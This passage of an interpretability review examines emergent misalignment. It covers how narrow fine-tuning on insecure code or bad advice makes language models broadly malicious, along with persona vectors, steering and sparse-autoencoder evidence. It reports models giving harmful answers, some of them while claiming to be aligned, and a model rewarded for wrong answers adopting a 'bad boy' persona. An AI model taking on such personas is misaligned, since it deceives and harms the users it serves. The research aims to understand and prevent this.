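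Two members of the original team have acknowledged the difficulty. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the latents that change most need not cause the behaviour. They propose a different score, which they compute within the fine-tuned model:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

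In this formula $a_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $d_i$ is the latent's direction. The gradient $g_t$ measures how a small change in $a_t$ would affect the loss on a particular answer. The product is large when adding more of the direction would make the answer likelier and the activation already contains an unusual amount of it. A latent that could have produced the answer but was inactive scores about zero. The researchers compared the scores of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts. The 100 latents with the largest differences included more that could steer the model than the 100 whose activation had changed most. The score is better evidence of what caused an answer than the change in activation is, but it cannot show whether fine-tuning amplified that cause, because it does not compare the model with the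 model before fine-tuning.

A persona feature can also become somewhat more active without making the model misaligned. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, latent #10 became noticeably more active with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. They reasonably treat this early rise as a possible warning sign.

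Vetter and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They reasoned that if pretraining documents about villains gave a model its villain features, training on those documents again might activate the features and cause misalignment. They searched a million web pages for the ones that most strongly activated each of 23 misalignment-inducing latents. The pages came from Olmo 3's open pretraining corpus because the four models' own training data is not public. The top pages included fictional villains, accounts of coercive control, and much political sarcasm. Fine-tuning on a latent's top 1,000 pages increased its activation in 21 of 23 cases.

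Training on these pages did not reliably make the models misaligned. For three of the latents, the researchers cleaned up the pages and paired each with a suitable question, keeping the human author's content and tone. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of answers were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same pages. With these, the highest rate was 10.8%, with 5% of answers incoherent, when Gemma 2 trained on pairs based on the pages for Gemma 3's "evil" latent. Gemma 3 reached 10.4% on pairs from those pages, compared with 4.0% at the same learning rate on pairs written in the same way from random pages, so the villainous content mattered as well as the form.

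Wang and colleagues had seen something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written errors, including real vulnerable code. Latent #10 barely responded, and misalignment stayed below 1% once they excluded incoherent models. Vetter and colleagues suggest that synthetic answers cause misalignment because they attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role. If so, the important change is a new connection between two existing features, which causes the stronger firing. Their experiment can't settle this, because the human-written pages also damaged the models' ability to answer questions at all.

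### From steering to amplification

The conclusion that fine-tuning amplified an existing feature rests on several premises:

1. Adding a direction to the original model produces the behaviour.
2. The original model already used that direction to represent something related.
3. On the same prompts, the direction is more active after fine-tuning.
4. Removing the extra activity from the fine-tuned model removes the behaviour.
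5. The direction has the same meaning and effects in both models.

Steering can show that a model has a usable persona direction, but not that fine-tuning will use it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested this in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code and measuring whether its activations moved towards a persona direction, computed from misaligned and aligned responses. The original model and the persona direction were the same in every run. With a rank-one LoRA adapter, the movement had a cosine similarity of 0.17 with the persona direction, and 10.4% of answers were misaligned. As they raised the rank to 64, misalignment fell to 1.3%, while the rate of insecure code tended to rise. When they trained all the parameters on the same data, the activations moved slightly away from the persona (a similarity of −0.10) and misalignment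 stayed near 0.3%. Drake and Eberstadt think a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to build a dedicated solution for insecure code, so it uses the persona instead. The pattern did not appear in the 7B and 14B models, and bad medical advice caused misalignment of about 22% even under full fine-tuning.

There is good but partial evidence that removing the persona direction reduces misalignment. In a model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own persona direction in a band of layers cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, while ablating a random direction left it at about 22%. The remaining half must have arisen by some other route or depended on the same direction elsewhere in the network. Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the direction instead of ablating it. This is weaker evidence that the direction is necessary, because a strong subtraction can push a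 feature below its original level and suppress a behaviour that the feature never caused. In Vetter and colleagues' replication, the latents that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it across subjects.

The claim that training itself uses the direction has better support. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the persona direction from a 7B model's activations while it trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment afterwards rose from 24% to 50%, whereas subtracting random directions gave 15–19%. The optimizer probably compensated by learning to produce more of the direction. Together with the loss measurements on GPT-4o, this result makes it hard to dismiss the persona as a by-product.

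The averages don't show whether the feature kept its old triggers. If a latent that once fired on a villain's speech now fires on a bored user's greeting, its average over the 44 prompts is higher because its trigger changed. Much of what researchers call amplification in these models may be a mixture of stronger responses to old triggers and responses to new ones.

There is also no single persona to amplify. Drake and Eberstadt computed directions from models trained on four harmful datasets and corrected for the directions in which activations vary most. The code and medical directions had a similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs were at 0.12 or below. Repeating the code training with new seeds gave similarities of 0.75–0.84, so noise does not explain the low similarity between datasets. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and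 Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six narrow datasets and found a corresponding split in behaviour. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned. Others gave harmful answers but identified as aligned AI systems, which one would not expect from a model that had simply adopted a villainous persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also argues that emergent misalignment involves more than shifting weight from one existing character to another.

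### Which model already had the feature?

In all the steering experiments on GPT-4o, Llama and Gemma, the "original" model was a chat model that had already been through post-training. That post-training could have created the persona feature or given it its effect on the assistant's behaviour. Showing that the feature existed before fine-tuning on bad advice therefore does not show that it existed in the base model.

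The GPT-4o dictionary was trained on the base model, so it could not have found a feature that the base model lacked. Latent #10 fires on morally questionable characters in the base model's activations, which means the direction and at least some of its meaning came from before post-training. But Wang and colleagues steered the chat model, and their result does not show whether the base model's later layers would turn the direction into a malicious answer. If they would not, post-training repurposed the direction before fine-tuning on bad advice amplified it. Arditi and Chen trained their dictionaries on chat models, and Vetter and colleagues reused them for Llama and Qwen, so for those two models even the direction's presence in the base model is an assumption. Arditi and Chen also found that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text yielded substantially fewer misalignment-related latents,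 though they considered this finding preliminary.

The direct test is to extract a persona direction from a base checkpoint and steer that same checkpoint with it. Drake and Eberstadt came close to this test with Qwen2.5 32B. A classifier reading the base model's activations could tell misaligned responses from aligned ones with a score of about 0.89, and shuffling the labels reduced it to chance. But steering the base model along the direction mostly made its output incoherent. When they added a persona direction from one model to another that shared only its pretraining, 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. They conclude that the base model represents the persona but cannot reliably express it.

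An alternative reading is that the base model already represents malicious text, because predicting web pages well requires it, and that post-training linked this representation to the assistant's behavior. One of their results counts against this. Fine-tuning the base model directly on insecure code with a low-rank adapter made 1.8% of its answers misaligned, about 1.4 percentage points more than fine-tuning on secure code did. The effect is small, but it occurred without any chat training. So even if the base model lacks the link, fine-tuning may easily build it from what the model already represents.

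They also tested whether misalignment is just the loss of chat training's effects, as Arditi and Chen's loose hypothesis might suggest. All four kinds of fine-tuned chat model moved back towards the base model by a similar amount, whether they were trained on secure or insecure code and whichever method was used. Only the low-rank models trained on insecure code also moved towards the persona, and only they became noticeably misaligned.

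### The argument from a scalar reward

Wang and colleagues offer one argument for reuse that does not depend on any dictionary. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded incorrect answers in a narrow field, and it too became broadly misaligned. In supervised fine-tuning, a model might learn malice from traces of it in thousands of written answers, but here the training signal was only a numerical reward. The researchers infer that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. The model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona, which fits this account.

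A rough calculation somewhat supports the argument. If a training run grades 10,000 answers as right or wrong, the grades contain at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. One arbitrary direction takes about 8 kilobytes, so the rewards alone could not specify every number in a new direction.

However, training can also assemble something new from what is already in the model, because each update depends on the model's answers and existing weights as well as the reward. Networks that start from random weights have learned board games from wins and losses alone, given enough games. The argument does support the claim that broad misalignment was a short step from where o3-mini started. Strengthening an existing feature would be a short step, but so would connecting two existing features.

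Safety training does not seem necessary for these models to connect bad car advice with other wrongdoing, such as bank robbery. It could have created the connection by teaching the models to avoid all kinds of wrongdoing, but Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" o3-mini, trained without safety data, and it became substantially more misaligned than the standard one. With GPT-4o and supervised fine-tuning, the helpful-only and standard models became misaligned to a similar degree. Both versions had still gone through the rest of post-training.

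## Whether the assistant's character comes from pretraining

Pretraining on ordinary text seems to give a model its villainous characters, and it may also supply the helpful character that users normally meet. If so, post-training would select and adjust an existing character instead of building one. Testing this requires evidence from base models, but most of the steering experiments on emergent misalignment used chat models.

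### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named this idea and described it in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they credit it to earlier writers. A model trained to predict text has to simulate the people and characters who appear in it, because the next sentence of a story depends on what its characters want. Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters personas. Post-training "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *The persona selection model*, this refinement stays "roughly within the space of existing personas".

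In the strictest version, fine-tuning works like updating a belief on evidence. Each training answer raises the weight of the personas that would have given it:

$$P(\text{persona}\mid\text{answer}) \propto P(\text{answer}\mid\text{persona})\,P(\text{persona})$$

Suppose a model starts with 90% weight on the Assistant being an honest programmer and 10% on it being a malicious one. If the malicious programmer would write a certain piece of insecure code half the time and the honest one 1% of the time, a single example raises the malicious persona's weight to 85%. Such reweighting would explain why the effects of training on insecure code spread to other subjects. It would also limit fine-tuning, since reweighting can't produce a persona whose initial weight was zero.

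Marks and colleagues think the strict version is too strong, and one of their own experiments counts against it. They wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a question about dice and a request for help poisoning a city's water supply, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic chat model, continue the message. The coin landed on the dice question 88% of the time and on the poisoning request 1% of the time. Across many variants of this test, the base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. Post-training therefore changed the model's predictions even for text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model generates.

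Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside models. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its chat version. Latents for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm fire on pretraining text in which people show those traits, and adding the latents to a chat model's activations makes the Assistant show them too. Latents for older chatbots, such as Amazon's Alexa, are often active in ordinary conversations with the Assistant. GPT-4o's toxic persona latent fits the same pattern. But Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be skewed, because researchers will mostly find inherited features if those are easier to interpret than features built in post-training.

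Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the persona selection model is complete, because post-training might also create goals that belong to no persona. They are also unsure whether it will hold as developers do more post-training, which gives more opportunity to build something new. Developers scaled up post-training substantially in 2025, and their intuition is that the model did not become a worse guide afterwards. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a LessWrong essay, grants that persona selection has had successes but calls the theory incomplete even for today's systems.

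"Refines" could also describe almost any change. To test the idea on activations, researchers need a narrower prediction that the base model already has directions for the Assistant's traits, that its later layers already turn those directions into matching behaviour, and that post-training mainly changes when and how strongly the directions are active.

### How a persona vector is computed

Most of the tests use persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. To find the vector for "evil" in a chat model, researchers write pairs of instructions, one calling for the trait and one for its opposite, and have the model answer the same questions under both. A second language model scores every answer for the trait and for coherence. The researchers discard answers that are incoherent or out of character, average the residual stream at one layer over the tokens of the remaining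 answers, and subtract:

$$v_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{+} - \bar h_\ell^{-}$$

Here $\bar h_\ell^{+}$ is the average at layer $\ell$ for answers that show the trait, and $\bar h_\ell^{-}$ is the average for answers that show its opposite. The subtraction removes what the two sets share, such as their topics. It leaves the trait and anything else that differs consistently between the sets, which for "evil" might include violent vocabulary.

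Base models are not trained to follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the method. They described a character called Alex, either as someone intent on causing harm or as someone with a strong conscience, and had the model continue a sentence such as one about Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. They then steered with

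$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + c\,\mu_\ell\,\frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert}$$

where $\mu_\ell$ is the typical length of an activation vector in the model they were steering. This scaling keeps the push comparable across checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from different points in training, because activations change in length during pretraining. For three of their four traits they used $c = 0.5$ on the base checkpoints, so the added vector was half as long as a typical activation.

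### Tracing the vectors through pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this method to 17 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, taken between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens. They studied four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. At each checkpoint, they computed a vector for each trait and added it to that same checkpoint's activations while the model continued 20 neutral prompts about Alex. They then measured how far the trait score rose on a scale of 0 to 100.

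The vectors began to work at about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model wrote that Alex would deal with business competitors by producing things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them. The directions may have formed earlier, but the earliest checkpoints couldn't write coherent text in character, so there was nothing to average. The evil vector reached its full effect almost at once, while humour was still hard to induce at the end of pretraining. The first vectors can't have come from the instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining, because that data was introduced much later.

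Drake and Eberstadt had less success steering a Qwen base model, perhaps because answering a user maliciously is harder for a base model than writing about a cruel Alex. Even on Olmo, the effects were moderate. At the end of pretraining, the evil vector raised the average evil score from 1.5 to about 13 on the Alex prompts and from 1.3 to about 23 on prompts written as dialogue.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues then added the pretraining vectors to Olmo's post-trained versions. Vectors from early checkpoints still brought out the traits in the final chat model, though later ones worked better. Supervised fine-tuning made rudeness harder to induce but evil easier. Evil and sycophancy became harder to induce only after DPO, and the final reinforcement learning stage made them only slightly harder still. The researchers attribute the rise in evil after supervised fine-tuning to vectors being easier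 to extract from instruction-tuned models. That can't explain the rise in these transfer tests, because every vector came from the base model.

They conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". The weaker effect after DPO doesn't quite support this description, because the experimenters chose how much of the direction to add. Later layers may have become less responsive to the direction, which would be a change in its downstream effects. Or the chat model's own activations may now lie so far towards "harmless" that adding the same amount no longer moves them into the evil range. Only the second explanation resembles turning down a volume. Measuring how strongly both models activate the direction on the same texts would help distinguish the two.

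The results partly held for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Its earliest available checkpoint, at 1.4% of pretraining, yielded working vectors, and most early vectors for sycophancy and impoliteness also worked on the chat version. But evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens, out of about 15 trillion, had almost no effect on the chat version, so for that trait and model the evidence for inheritance comes only from the last part of training.

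### Does successful steering show that the feature is the same?

The earliest usable vectors in Olmo have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final pretraining vectors. This is far above chance, since two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But only 9% of the early vector's squared length lies along the final one. Adding an early vector half as long as a typical activation moves the activation by 15% of its length along the final direction and by 48% at right angles to it. If the 15% is enough to steer the model, the rest of the early vector may have no effect. Steering with each part separately would show which one matters.

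The low similarity doesn't prove that the features are different, either. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed the evil vector of the finished base model in three ways, from descriptions of Alex, from dialogues and from short stories. The three vectors had similarities below 0.5 with one another, even though they were meant to capture the same trait in the same model. This makes a similarity of 0.3 across nearly all of pretraining less surprising. Each vector still produced evil continuations in the other two formats, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories was too small to be statistically reliable. Successful steering therefore cannot identify a single feature, since many different directions can bring out the same behaviour.

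Control experiments rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that any strong disturbance makes the model sound evil or sycophantic. At five pretraining checkpoints, the researchers replaced each persona vector with a random direction of the same length. They also tried vectors computed from the same texts with the trait labels randomly shuffled. Both kinds of control had effects near zero, while the real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times as large. In 8 of 10 comparisons, the controls made the model less sycophantic.

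However, these controls tested vectors on the pretraining checkpoints, while the claim about inheritance depends on transfer to the chat model. They also can't distinguish "evil" from a related concept such as violence or hostility. Steering with the impolite vector and measuring evil would be a useful control, especially since the evil and impolite vectors moved in parallel during pretraining.

The content of the traits changed too. The researchers sorted the evil texts by motive and found that sadism became more common early in pretraining. Sycophantic texts became less likely to avoid a problem by answering indirectly. So the early evil vector came from texts that expressed a somewhat different kind of evil, and it may have captured a cruder concept.

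Neighbouring checkpoints had similar vectors throughout, which suggests that one direction changed gradually rather than that one feature replaced another. The transfer results show that the later layers of Olmo's chat model still respond to a direction from very early in training. This is good evidence that the chat model inherited its sensitivity to that direction, but weaker evidence that "evil" stayed one feature with the same inputs and meaning. Less drift does not necessarily mean better transfer. Apertus's vectors drifted less overall than Olmo's during the period studied, yet its early evil vectors barely steered the chat model.

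### The Assistant Axis in base models

The traits in the pretraining trace are mostly ones that developers try to suppress. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked instead for the helpful character. The researchers had chat models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with 1,200 responses for each role. They averaged the activations for each role and for the model's default behaviour. The Assistant Axis is the default average minus the mean of the averages for roles the model fully adopted.

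Post-training evidently left many other characters in place, since steering a chat model away from the Assistant along this axis makes it more likely to adopt another identity. When told to act as an economist, Qwen 3 32B normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but under steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. At extreme strengths, models tended to write in mystical, theatrical prose.

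To test what the axis represented before post-training, Lu and colleagues computed it in the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", collected 400 completions for each opening and steering strength, and used another model to categorise them. Steering towards the Assistant produced more descriptions of supportive and professional work, such as that of a therapist or consultant, and fewer of a religious or spiritual purpose. It also produced more self-descriptions as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly reflects helpful human characters from pretraining and gains other associations, including being an AI, during post-training.

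This experiment applies an axis from a chat model to a base model, so it shows only that the base model can respond to the axis. The axis could also be the sum of a "helpful professional" direction from pretraining and a component added by fine-tuning that the base model ignores, and the base model would still behave as Lu and colleagues observed.

Lu and colleagues also compared the directions themselves. They ran the Gemma base model on text that its chat version had written in each role, and computed the directions along which the roles differ most. The top three had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts in the chat model. The two models' averages for the same role had similarities above 0.99, but if the researchers compared them before subtracting what all roles have in common, that shared part could account for most of the similarity. The match between the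 top three directions is better evidence that the base model already distinguished characters in much the same way. This comparison covers how the base model processes text written in character, not whether it would write such text itself.

Judging from these experiments, pretraining seems to supply directions that distinguish characters, a cluster of helpful human professions, and later layers that can turn those directions into fitting text. Post-training makes a chat prompt reliably activate the helpful cluster by default, even when nothing in the prompt asks for it. It also adds the Assistant's identity as an AI, which needn't be a new feature, since pretraining text describes many chatbots and robots. Post-training could have connected an existing "AI" feature to an existing "helpful professional" feature, making a new circuit from old features. These steering results can't distinguish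 that connection from a new feature.

### Can fine-tuning damage the range of characters?

If fine-tuning only selects among personas, it should change which one the Assistant resembles and leave the model's ability to play the others intact. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* tests this in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models fine-tuned on insecure code, with versions fine-tuned on secure code as controls. Each version of a model played 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. As each persona, it rated its agreement with 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times per statement, which gave about 30,000 ratings per version.

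Fine-tuning on insecure code pushed the ratings toward the extremes. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The researchers also measured how far fine-tuning moved the whole distribution of ratings, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Averaged over all pairings of the four models, the divergence was 2.03 bits from the original to the insecure versions and 0.57 bits from the original to the secure ones.

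The same persona also became less consistent. Robustness, the inverse of the average spread between repeated answers, fell by 75% after training on insecure code. It fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss did not come from harmful content. Most answers that varied after training on secure code did so by only one point, while training on insecure code more often led to differences of two points or more.

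Another measure, susceptibility, which is the spread between different personas' average answers, rose by 70%. The word "collapse" doesn't quite fit this result, because if the personas were simply merging, their average answers should become more alike and susceptibility should fall. The paper's explanation is that the personas have become cruder, so characters who once differed by a point now give opposite answers.

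Several controls make general damage a less likely explanation. None of the four models showed a statistically detectable loss on a broad test of knowledge. GPT-4o also answered all 300 questions correctly when it had to look up a number in a table and reply in the questionnaire's format. On a personality questionnaire, the share of GPT-4o's answers at the ends of the scale rose from 30% to 60% after insecure training, but fell slightly after secure training.

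The researchers also checked whether the insecure models resembled villains. When three of the original models played eight toxic characters, including a corrupt gang enforcer and a cult lieutenant, they rated care and fairness low. The insecure versions of those models, answering as themselves, still rated care and fairness highly, and rated loyalty, authority or purity more highly than before. These results give little support to the idea that the insecure models had adopted one of the eight characters, though a model could have adopted another one, such as a villain who claims to be virtuous.

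To look for a change inside a model, the researchers gave three versions of Qwen3-235B (original, secure and insecure) 1,000 persona descriptions and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. They measured how many directions the personas varied along, using the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. The ratio is 10 if the personas vary equally along ten directions and not at all along others, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation lies along one direction. It would stay the same if the only change were that every persona moved towards "evil" by the same amount.

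At the final layer, the insecure model's ratio was 10.5% lower than the original's, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than in the secure model. But averaged over all 94 layers, the gap between the insecure and secure models was only 0.52 points. The model prepares its next token at the final layer, so the drop there may partly mean that it now begins its replies to different personas in more similar ways. The experiment used only one training run for each kind of code, and both runs damaged this model badly. Its coherence score on open questions fell from 99 out of 100 to 46 after secure training and 51 after insecure training.

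The questionnaire results are therefore better evidence for collapse than the probe is. They count against pure selection but could still fit the broader persona selection model. Marks and colleagues already attribute some strange errors to limits on how well a model can portray the Assistant, and could treat damaged personas the same way. Selection might also pull some personas towards villainy more than others, which would change the participation ratio without destroying anything. The collapse paper accepts that selection and damage can happen together and proposes an experiment to separate them. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while training it to keep its original answers in each persona. If the Assistant still became malicious while the other characters stayed intact, that would show that selection can cause misalignment without collapse.

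## Existing features that fire on new inputs

Fine-tuning could change which texts activate a feature without changing the feature's direction or effects. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift and argue that chat training works mainly this way, by recombining concepts the base model already had. Their main tool is a sparse autoencoder, which they train on the base model and then apply to the chat model's activations.

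### Moving a dictionary from base to chat

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested whether a dictionary works on a model it wasn't trained on. They trained one dictionary on a middle layer of a base model and a second on the same layer of its chat version, using web text for both. They then replaced the chat model's activations with each dictionary's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. For Mistral 7B, the loss was 1.70 with the original activations, 1.78 with the chat dictionary's reconstruction and 1.80 with the base dictionary's. Setting the activations to zero raised the loss to 10.37.

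By that measure the base dictionary transferred almost perfectly, but it left more variance unexplained in the chat models. The Mistral base dictionary left 32% of the variance unexplained in the base model and 39% in the chat model. For a small Qwen model, the figure rose from 26% to 41%. Evidently the later layers can still predict web text well despite a fair amount of error, so a nearly unchanged loss doesn't show that the dictionary captured everything chat training had changed.

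These figures exclude fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly text-opening markers and line breaks, whose activation vectors are unusually long and which the transferred dictionaries reconstructed very badly. Transfer also failed completely on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual. For Mistral, Kissane and colleagues fixed the problem with long vectors by training the base dictionary further on the chat model's activations, using 5 million tokens compared with the 800 million used to train the original chat dictionary. That so little training was enough suggests that most of the base dictionary still applied. But the 5 million tokens were also web text, so the dictionary had little chance to learn anything specific to conversations.

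Galichin and colleagues extended the test to six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents, with 100 active on any one token, on 2 billion tokens of web text. Switching the base model's input from web text to chat text added about 5 percentage points of unexplained variance, and then switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3. For Qwen, unexplained variance rose very little at either step, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in its pretraining data. If they are right, Qwen is a poor test of whether chat training adds features, because its base model had already trained on similar material.

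### Same tokens, different latents

A dictionary might transfer well simply because the two models' activations are nearly identical. To check this, Galichin and colleagues ran both versions of each model on the same 10 million tokens of web text and kept only the tokens on which the two activation vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up about 13% of tokens in the early and late layers and 17% in the middle ones. On them, the researchers computed two ratios. The explained ratio is

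$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{\mathrm{chat}},\, \hat x_{\mathrm{chat}})}{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{\mathrm{chat}},\, x_{\mathrm{base}})}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, $x_{\mathrm{base}}$ and $x_{\mathrm{chat}}$ are the two models' activations, and $\hat x_{\mathrm{chat}}$ is the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation. The denominator is the error one would make by using the base activation in place of the chat activation. A ratio below 1 therefore means that the dictionary captures some of what differs between the models. The measured values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

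The intersection ratio compares the sets of latents active in the two models, $f_{\mathrm{base}}$ and $f_{\mathrm{chat}}$:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|f_{\mathrm{base}} \cap f_{\mathrm{chat}}|}{|f_{\mathrm{base}} \cup f_{\mathrm{chat}}|}$$

The overlap score is 1 if the same latents are active in both models and 0 if none are shared. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active in each, the two models shared between 18 and 67. So where the chat model diverged, the base dictionary could still partly reconstruct its activations, but it used many latents that it didn't use for the base model. Galichin and colleagues take this to confirm feature drift.

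An explained ratio of 0.7 still leaves a lot of room for new features, because the dictionary's error is 70% as large as the entire difference between the two models. The dictionary would make some of that error on the base model too, but the ratio doesn't show how much.

The intersection ratio also needs a baseline, because any sufficiently large disturbance changes which 100 latents are most active. Researchers could add random noise to the base activations until the similarity fell to the same level, then count how many of those latents had changed. Repeating the measurement with other dictionaries would also help. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features when only the random seed differed. The type Galichin and colleagues used was more sensitive to the seed than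 the older standard type.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that the active latents can change a lot even when the activations barely change. He fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, including school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The results therefore concern further fine-tuning, not the step from base to chat. Throughout, he used a dictionary trained on the original chat model.

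After 2,000 examples of the sentence task, activations in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, but the lists of latent activations had a similarity of only 0.56. After refusal training, the two figures were 0.98 and 0.71. Chopra concludes that the activations appear stable even though their meaning has changed substantially.

Components that stay constant across texts may explain the gap between activation similarity and latent similarity. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) point out in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that activations contain such components. If they account for 90% of an activation's squared length and fine-tuning leaves them unchanged, an overall similarity of 0.96 implies a similarity of only 0.6 for the part that varies with the text, because $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.96$. Latents mostly describe the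 varying part, so a latent similarity near 0.6 would be unsurprising. On this account, the activation similarity is misleading, and fine-tuning did change how the model represents the text.

It is harder to interpret which latents changed. Chopra reports that, after training on the sentence task, 40% of the latents most often switched on or off in the late layer concern computer code, which the task doesn't involve, but the sample is only ten latents. He also suggests that safety training, unusually, acts mostly on early layers, because it changed 30 latents in an early layer and 10 in a late one. But his procedure lists ten latents for each unusual direction of change, so these totals only reflect three such directions in the early layer and one in the late layer. Measured by latent similarity, safety training changed the late layer more than the early one, as the other tasks did.

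### Rebuilding refusal from old latents

Galichin and colleagues' most detailed evidence concerns refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They gave the base and chat models harmful and harmless requests and, for each model, ranked the base dictionary's latents by how much more they fired on the harmful ones. They then combined the top 64 latents from each ranking to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible.

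The chat model's 64 latents gave the cosine similarity of 0.51 reported earlier, while the base model's gave 0.34. The two sets shared only 5 latents. Interventions confirmed that the chat model's latents matter for refusal.

Fine-tuning would produce this pattern if it changed which inputs activate existing features. The chat model seems to mark a harmful request with directions that a dictionary could learn from the base model, but most of them are not the directions the base model uses for the same request.

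However, a latent outside the base model's top 64 may still have been active there, since it could have ranked 65th. The chat model also received each request inside its usual conversation template, while the base model received the request followed by a line break, and the researchers recorded activations at the last token before the answer. Some latents may have appeared in only one set because of the template. Giving the base model the same template would test this. Galichin and colleagues also don't establish what the 64 latents responded to in the base model or what effects they had there, so fine-tuning may have changed what some of them do as well as what triggers them.

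A cosine similarity of 0.51 also leaves about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained ($1 - 0.51^2$). For the base model's latents, the unexplained share is 88%.

Using more latents would reduce the remainder. With the chat model's latents, it fell from 81% at 32 latents to 74% at 64 and was still falling. But enough latents would rebuild any direction, so reducing the remainder this way can't establish that the base model had the parts.

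How much 64 latents would explain by chance is also unclear. Directions chosen at random would explain about 3% of an unrelated vector ($64/2304$), while the best-aligned random directions in the earlier baseline explained about a quarter. Galichin and colleagues' selection falls between these two cases, because a latent fires when an activation points in its direction, so latents that fire more on harmful requests will tend to point along the refusal direction. The geometry alone is therefore weak evidence that refusal is built from existing features, and the interventions are stronger evidence.

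### Is the remainder new?

The missing 74% might be something chat training created or an error in the dictionary. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, give a reason to suspect a dictionary error. They trained two dictionaries on a small Qwen chat model, one on web text and the other on a large collection of chatbot conversations, and tried to rebuild the model's refusal direction with each. It took more than 32 latents from the web dictionary to do better than a single latent from the conversation dictionary, which fired mainly at the end of harmful requests. The closest equivalent in the web dictionary seemed to respond more generally to mentions of harm, such as the word "bomb".

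They then trained the same two kinds of dictionary on the base model. The base model's conversation dictionary rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat model's web dictionary did. So for this task, a dictionary's training text mattered more than which of the two models it was trained on. This is probably because web pages seldom contain harmful instructions addressed to an assistant, so a dictionary with about 32,000 latents gains little from using one for them. Galichin and colleagues' dictionaries were also trained only on web text, so part of their remainder may consist of directions that the base model had but the dictionary missed. The Qwen experiment used one small model and one dictionary of each kind, so it can't show how large that part is.

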